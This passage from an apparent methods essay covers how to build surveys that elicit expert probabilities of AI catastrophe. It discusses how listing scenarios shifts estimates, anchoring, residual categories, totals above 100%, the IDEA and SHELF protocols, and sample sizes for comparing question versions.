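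The 2025 results show why the questions would have to vary. The median forecast for annual revenue was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI also dropped one of the four risk categories and raised its ratings for the other three, including one increase to which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance. On these questions, any wording that raised estimates would have seemed to improve accuracy. But the median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the biggest problem, and only about 0.6% did, so raising that estimate would have made it less accurate. Researchers who chose only subjects where forecasts were too low would conclude that longer lists make estimates more accurate.

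The survey would also have to be much larger. Suppose every question resembled the clerk's, with a true probability of 40% and average answers of 28% to the short version and 48% to the long one. The long version's Brier score would be better by only 0.008 on average, but on any one question it would be better by about 0.25 if the event happened and worse by about 0.15 if it didn't. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,400 unrelated questions. If the short version were 20 points too low and the long one exactly right, about 100 questions would be enough. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve this, because they would all be scored on the same events. Questions with numerical answers, such as revenue, should need fewer, since the size of each version's error can be measured.

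### From yearly forecasts to catastrophes

Success on such questions would transfer only partly to catastrophes, in part because accuracy varies by subject. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for two of the five test scores were almost exactly right, but people underestimated revenue by nearly half. A wording that improves forecasts of test scores may therefore do nothing for forecasts of catastrophes.

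Forecasts of rare political changes show the same unevenness. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Over longer periods, accuracy fell faster on subjects where the specialists had no advantage to begin with. The experts made their forecasts in 1988 and 1997, but Tetlock and colleagues could not score all of them until 2022.

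Most people also think catastrophes are much less probable than most events in a yearly survey. A list that adds two percentage points to each estimate does little harm when the estimate is 14%, as the clerk's was for storms, but two points is 20 times a true probability of 0.1%. So even if a test showed that longer lists improve forecasts on yearly questions, they might not improve forecasts about extinction. Adding some very unlikely events to the test, such as a leading AI company closing within the year, would help only a little, because forecasts of rare events are hard to score.

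The effect of reminders is more likely to carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. If naming a development improves researchers' forecasts because they had forgotten it, naming a neglected route to catastrophe may well improve them too. But the people who run a yearly survey can check each list against what actually happened, so they eventually learn what they left out. People who write a list of catastrophes have no such check, and they may have overlooked the same causes as everyone who answers it.

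## How should a questionnaire on AI risk be built?

Since nobody can check which wording gives the most accurate probability of an AI catastrophe, a questionnaire should at least measure how much its wording changes the answers. Guides to expert elicitation help with some of the design choices, but their advice is often based on custom. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a review that also included new experiments, found little empirical evidence for the recommendations on almost every choice of method.

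### The total first, or the parts first

If a survey asks for the overall probability first, no list has influenced the answer. It can then ask about separate scenarios and ask for the total again, as Hill did with the search planners, to see whether the list changed anyone's mind. But people tend to stay too close to a number they have already given, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan advises asking for the best estimate last. He imagines asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers an hour-long drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan asks for a best estimate only after several such questions. His advice concerns the range of a single quantity, but applied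 to AI risk it would favour asking about individual scenarios before asking for the total probability.

A survey can randomly assign half its respondents to estimate the total probability before they see a list of scenarios, and the other half to estimate it afterwards. Comparing the two groups shows how the list affects people who have not already committed to a total. The drawback is that each group has only half the sample.

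Randomising doesn't remove anchoring within each group. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* models each answer in an online or workbook survey as a mixture of the expert's real belief, an equal probability for each option, and the answers to two earlier questions. The size of the bias depends on question order and whether the questions share a screen. Some anchoring remains even in a carefully designed survey.

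The most important question should also come early. In Ding and Feldman's replication, people who answered the question about IBM's shares first gave an average of 22% with the two-possibility wording and 14% with the other wording. The difference disappeared among people who had already answered other questions. The early difference passed the researchers' strict threshold on only one of two tests, so it may be partly due to chance. Still, a survey that tests two wordings near the end could miss an effect it would have found at the start.

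### Scenarios missing from the list

The people who write a list can forget things too. Morgan and his colleagues develop cards listing factors with the experts before the interviews, and include blank cards for anything missing. Each expert sorts the cards by how strongly each factor affects the outcome, then by how much it adds to the uncertainty. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a study of AI and military technology, went further by having its 33 participants submit the issues before anyone scored them.

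In a large survey, a text box can replace the blank cards. Respondents should list only two or three scenarios in it, because people who struggle to think of many may conclude that few are left. They should do this after giving their first estimate of the total, since writing down scenarios also unpacks the question.

The text box also records what the respondent had in mind before she saw the list. If her estimate rises and the list includes a scenario she hadn't written down, the list may have reminded her of it. If she had already written down every scenario on the list, a reminder probably doesn't explain the rise. Asking her afterwards whether she had already thought of a scenario would take less work but be less reliable, because people easily believe they knew something all along. The text box has drawbacks too, since she may have thought of more than she wrote, and someone has to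 read and classify thousands of answers.

Morgan interviews experts instead, which costs more. He brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work, but more often she knows it and distrusts it. Unlike a questionnaire, an interviewer can quickly find out which is the case, but few projects could afford to interview a thousand people.

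The residual category should have its own question, such as "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe of a kind not listed here?" Respondents then have to consider it directly instead of giving it whatever remains from 100%. In a follow-up question, they can divide that probability between scenarios they could name and scenarios nobody has thought of.

A direct question also biases answers, because it offers only two options. Under the option-count formula, with a weight of 0.8 on the evidence, someone whose evidence supports 1% for "other" would answer 2.5% to the direct question, but 1.8% if "other" were one of six options. A survey should therefore collect both answers and publish them separately.

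### Do the answers have to add up to 100%?

The probabilities of separate scenarios can be added together only if each catastrophe belongs under exactly one heading. The instructions can say "count each catastrophe once, under the description that fits it best". Alternatively, they can let respondents count a catastrophe under every heading that applies, but the survey must then also ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, which can't be calculated from overlapping probabilities alone. Either rule makes the instructions longer, but having neither is worse because readers can't tell what the answers add up to, as the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues showed.

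People often give probabilities that total more than 100%, even when only one of the options can happen. *Format dependent probabilities* (Riege, Sulutvedt and Teigen, 2014) describes four pop musicians and disc jockeys who estimated, on Norwegian television, each of 20 songs' chances of winning the Eurovision Song Contest. Their totals ran from 295% to 975%. With only two options, most people see that one must lose if the other wins, and Ding and Feldman's participants mostly gave pairs of answers that added up to about 100% without any reminder.

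The form of the answer makes a large difference. Riege and her co-authors gave 30 students ten problems with four or five possible outcomes, including a version of the car that won't start. All the outcomes for a problem appeared together on the screen. Half the students picked a number for each outcome from a printed scale, and the other half had only a blank space:

| | Blank space | Scale from 0 to 100% |
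|---|---|---|
| Average total, four outcomes | 121% | 155% |
| Average total, five outcomes | 123% | 193% |
| Share of problems with a total of exactly 100% | 53% | 15% |
| Average time per problem | 76 seconds | 56 seconds |

An eye-tracking camera showed that the students with blank spaces looked back and forth between the outcomes about twice as often as those with scales. They seem to have compared the outcomes, while those with scales judged them one at a time. The study was small, but it replicated a difference that Riege and Teigen (2013) had found in *Additivity neglect in probability estimates*. AI surveys should therefore use blank spaces rather than sliders, and allow about a third more time. Verbal scales would be worse than either. When Morgan asked senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what "likely" meant, the lowest probability they attached to it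 varied by a factor of about 10,000.

Software can refuse to accept answers until they total 100%, but this erases the evidence that a respondent's first answers totalled 190%. The fault-tree studies also showed that people neglect missing causes even when the total is fixed. Riege and Teigen found that people's neglect of the 100% limit seemed unrelated to other kinds of subadditivity, so correcting one may not correct the others.

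A questionnaire works better if it saves the respondent's first answers, shows her what they imply, and then lets her revise them. If she gave an AI catastrophe 8% but her figures for its parts add up to 14%, the screen can show both numbers and let her change any of her answers. Whether she lowers the parts or raises the whole can show which answers she trusts more. But she may just pick the quickest way to make the numbers match, so the revised answers are more consistent without necessarily being more accurate.

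### What the established protocols offer

Two widely used protocols let experts revise their estimates. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the first, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts study the problem, give a private estimate, compare it with the others, discuss the differences, and then give a second anonymous estimate. The organisers average the second estimates. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts also begin alone and then talk, but the group then agrees on a single set of judgements.

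IDEA suits a study of wording better because it keeps every individual's answer. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains that IDEA participants also give lower and upper bounds before their best estimate, to reduce anchoring and overconfidence. Giving bounds won't necessarily reduce the effect of how scenarios are listed, since partition dependence also affects people who answer with ranges.

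In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 participants in eight groups, using 14 events whose outcomes they could later check. Such tests are valuable because most elicitation advice has never been tested this way. But they assess the protocol as a whole, and a protocol can improve forecasts of well-defined events without preventing the errors caused by a badly chosen list of scenarios.

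SHELF has a tool for probabilities that must add up to 100%. In *Dirichlet elicitation*, a worked example, an expert judges what proportion of patients will recover well, recover with lasting effects, or die. The medians are 55%, 30% and 15%, each with a range, and the software fits one joint distribution to all of them. Zapata-Vazquez, O’Hagan and Bastos (2014), in *Eliciting Expert Judgements about a Set of Proportions*, ask for more judgements than the calculation needs so that the extra ones can expose a poor fit. This is a good way to check whether an expert's answers make sense together, but it can't reveal a missing outcome because the software models only the three it was given.

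Discussion also complicates an experiment on wording, because respondents who saw no scenarios will soon hear about them from colleagues who saw a list. Researchers should therefore compare the versions of the questionnaire using only the private estimates people gave before talking.

### Three versions of one question

The surest way to measure the effect of a list is to give different lists to random groups, as AI Impacts did with its wordings about extinction. In the invented example below, every respondent reads the same instructions:

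> An AI catastrophe is an event that kills more than a million people within a year and would not have happened without an AI system. Divide 100% among the possibilities below, for the period from now to the end of 2050. If there is more than one catastrophe, count only the first. Count it under the description that fits it best.

The options depend on the version:

| Version A: packed | Version B: four scenarios and "other" | Version C: two scenarios merged |
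|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe | People use AI to kill outside a war between states | People use AI to kill outside a war between states, or states use AI in a war with each other |
| | States use AI in a war with each other | |
| | An AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it | An AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it |
| | An AI system that people depend on fails | An AI system that people depend on fails |
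| | An AI catastrophe of any other kind | An AI catastrophe of any other kind |
| No AI catastrophe | No AI catastrophe | No AI catastrophe |

The total for catastrophe is 100% minus the answer to the last option, so it means the same thing in every version. Version C repeats the full wording of both merged scenarios, so it reminds people of the same possibilities as version B and differs from it only in the number of boxes.

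After this question, people who saw version A list up to three ways a catastrophe could happen, then answer version B and see both totals. People who saw B or C answer the separate question about unlisted catastrophes. Everyone may revise their answers, and the survey saves the originals.

Suppose that respondents' evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe. The predictions for the average total are:

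| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of layout | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Support theory | Lowest, or equal | Same as A or higher | Same as B, or between A and B |
| Partition dependence, with a weight of 0.8 on the evidence | 8.7% | 11.6% | 11.1% |

In real data, "no effect" would mean that A and B have equal averages, whatever the level, because nobody knows which level the evidence supports. A higher total in B than in A would fit both of the other accounts. If B's total were lower, that would count against both, and the most likely cause would be a scenario that respondents found far-fetched.

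Version C helps separate the effect of reminders from the other causes. If the list raises the total only by reminding people of scenarios, B and C should have the same total. If the number of boxes matters, C's total should be lower. C's total could also be lower because people see less support for two scenarios in one box than for the same two in separate boxes, which the 1997 version of support theory allows.

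A fourth version could further separate the effect of listing scenarios from the effect of the number of answer boxes. It would name all the scenarios in the question but offer only two boxes, "an AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe". Under support theory, the list could raise the probability given to catastrophe. If only the number of boxes matters, that probability should stay at the level of version A. This version would need many more respondents.

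### How many people it takes

The number needed in each version depends on how much individual answers vary and how small a gap the researchers want to detect:

number per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. In AI Impacts' groups the standard deviations were 23 and 26 points, so 24 is a reasonable assumption. For a gap of three points, about the size of the one between AI Impacts' general and control wordings:

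2 × 7.84 × 24² / 3² = 1,004

Smaller gaps quickly become unaffordable:

| Gap between two averages | People per version | People for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 270 |
| 5 points | 360 | 1,080 |
| 3 points | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 points | 2,260 | 6,800 |
| 1 point | 9,030 | 27,100 |

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and offered payments of $50 to get its 2,778 respondents. Even a sample that large, split across three versions, would have 80% power to detect only gaps of 3.1 points or more. These figures also assume that the researchers choose one main comparison in advance, which here should be version A against version B. Testing all three pairs, with a significance threshold strict enough to account for the three tests, would require about 1,340 people per version.

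The predicted gap between the totals for B and C is less than half a percentage point, and detecting it would take about 45,000 people per version. Comparing only the answers for the merged scenarios with the sum of the answers when they are listed separately should take far fewer. If respondents give the merged option 4%, a 30% increase like the one in the car experiment would bring the sum for the two separate options to 5.2%. Answers for a single scenario should also vary less than the total. If their standard deviation is eight points, which is a guess, about 700 people per version would be enough.

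A panel of a few hundred experts could easily miss a small effect of wording. The 339 experts in the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel would make three groups of 113, large enough to detect a gap of about nine points. If the real gap were three points, the study would have only a 16% chance of detecting it, so finding no significant gap wouldn't show that the wording made no difference. A measured gap would have to reach 6.3 points to count as significant, so a study that did detect the three-point gap would report it as at least twice its real size.

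A recurring panel can measure the effect with fewer people by giving everyone both versions. Half of them answer version A in one wave and version B in a later one, and the rest answer in the opposite order. Comparing each person's two answers removes the differences between optimists and pessimists. If people's answers to the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, about 200 panellists in total could be enough to detect a three-point gap, compared with 2,000 if each person answered only one version. However, someone who remembers writing 10% in the spring may write it again in the autumn whatever the question looks like, so this design will tend to understate the effect.

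Some researchers try to correct for the layout instead of measuring its effect. In the weighted-average model from *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, the equal share of 50% adds the same amount to every yes-or-no answer, so subtracting one answer from another removes it. Suppose the evidence supports 4% for misuse and 7% for misuse or an accident, and has a weight of 90%. The answers will be 8.6% and 11.3%, and the difference of 2.7 points is close to the 3% that the evidence supports for an accident. But the subtraction combines the random errors in two answers, and the model fits badly at very low probabilities, so this correction is best used as a check on the raw figures.

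### Trying out the questions

Morgan says a good protocol takes considerable time and several rounds of changes to the format and wording. His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* also discusses repeated testing. Besides having test respondents think aloud, as AI Impacts did, researchers could check a list of scenarios by asking them to sort a dozen disasters, such as terrorists using an AI system to design a virus, under its headings. If respondents disagree about where the virus goes, the headings need rewriting.

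Language models could do some of this work, such as sorting hundreds of invented disasters in a few minutes to find the ones that fit two headings or none. It is much less clear whether they can predict how a list will change people's estimates. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models break the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors, but a resemblance on simple questions doesn't mean that a model's estimates would shift by the same three points as those of a group of AI researchers.

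Researchers could check whether a model's answers match people's by giving it the wordings that AI Impacts has already tested on people. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because the model may have been trained on the published results. A fairer check would use new wordings and compare the model's answers with unpublished answers from people. Until a model passes such a check on questions about AI risk, its answers can help improve a draft questionnaire but shouldn't determine the sample size or replace a trial with human respondents.

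### What to publish

Researchers should publish every figure with the exact question and the full list of options, including any instruction about overlap. The first report on slow, moderate and rapid progress left out the words "best matching", and omitting a phrase like that can change what the probabilities mean.

Researchers should also report the result for each version. Averaging the versions hides the effect the experiment was meant to measure, and the average depends on which versions the researchers included. With the partition-dependence figures above, averaging all three versions gives 10.5%, while dropping version C gives 10.2%, even though nobody's beliefs about AI have changed. A summary that shows the effect might read: "The average was 9% when the question named no scenarios and 12% when it named four. The gap was 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5."

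Researchers should report the residual on its own line, with the figure from the list, the figure from the direct question and a summary of what respondents wrote. They should never calculate it by subtracting published medians from 100%. They should also report how many respondents' first answers did not add up to 100%, and the averages before and after revision.

Morgan would go further and avoid combining experts' judgments at all. He argues that if experts hold very different theories about how something works, the combined distribution may represent nobody's view, and it is better to show the range. For AI risk, a chart with one dot per respondent for each version of the questionnaire would show that range. Researchers should also release the anonymous individual answers, so that others can add up each person's probabilities across scenarios before taking an average or a median.
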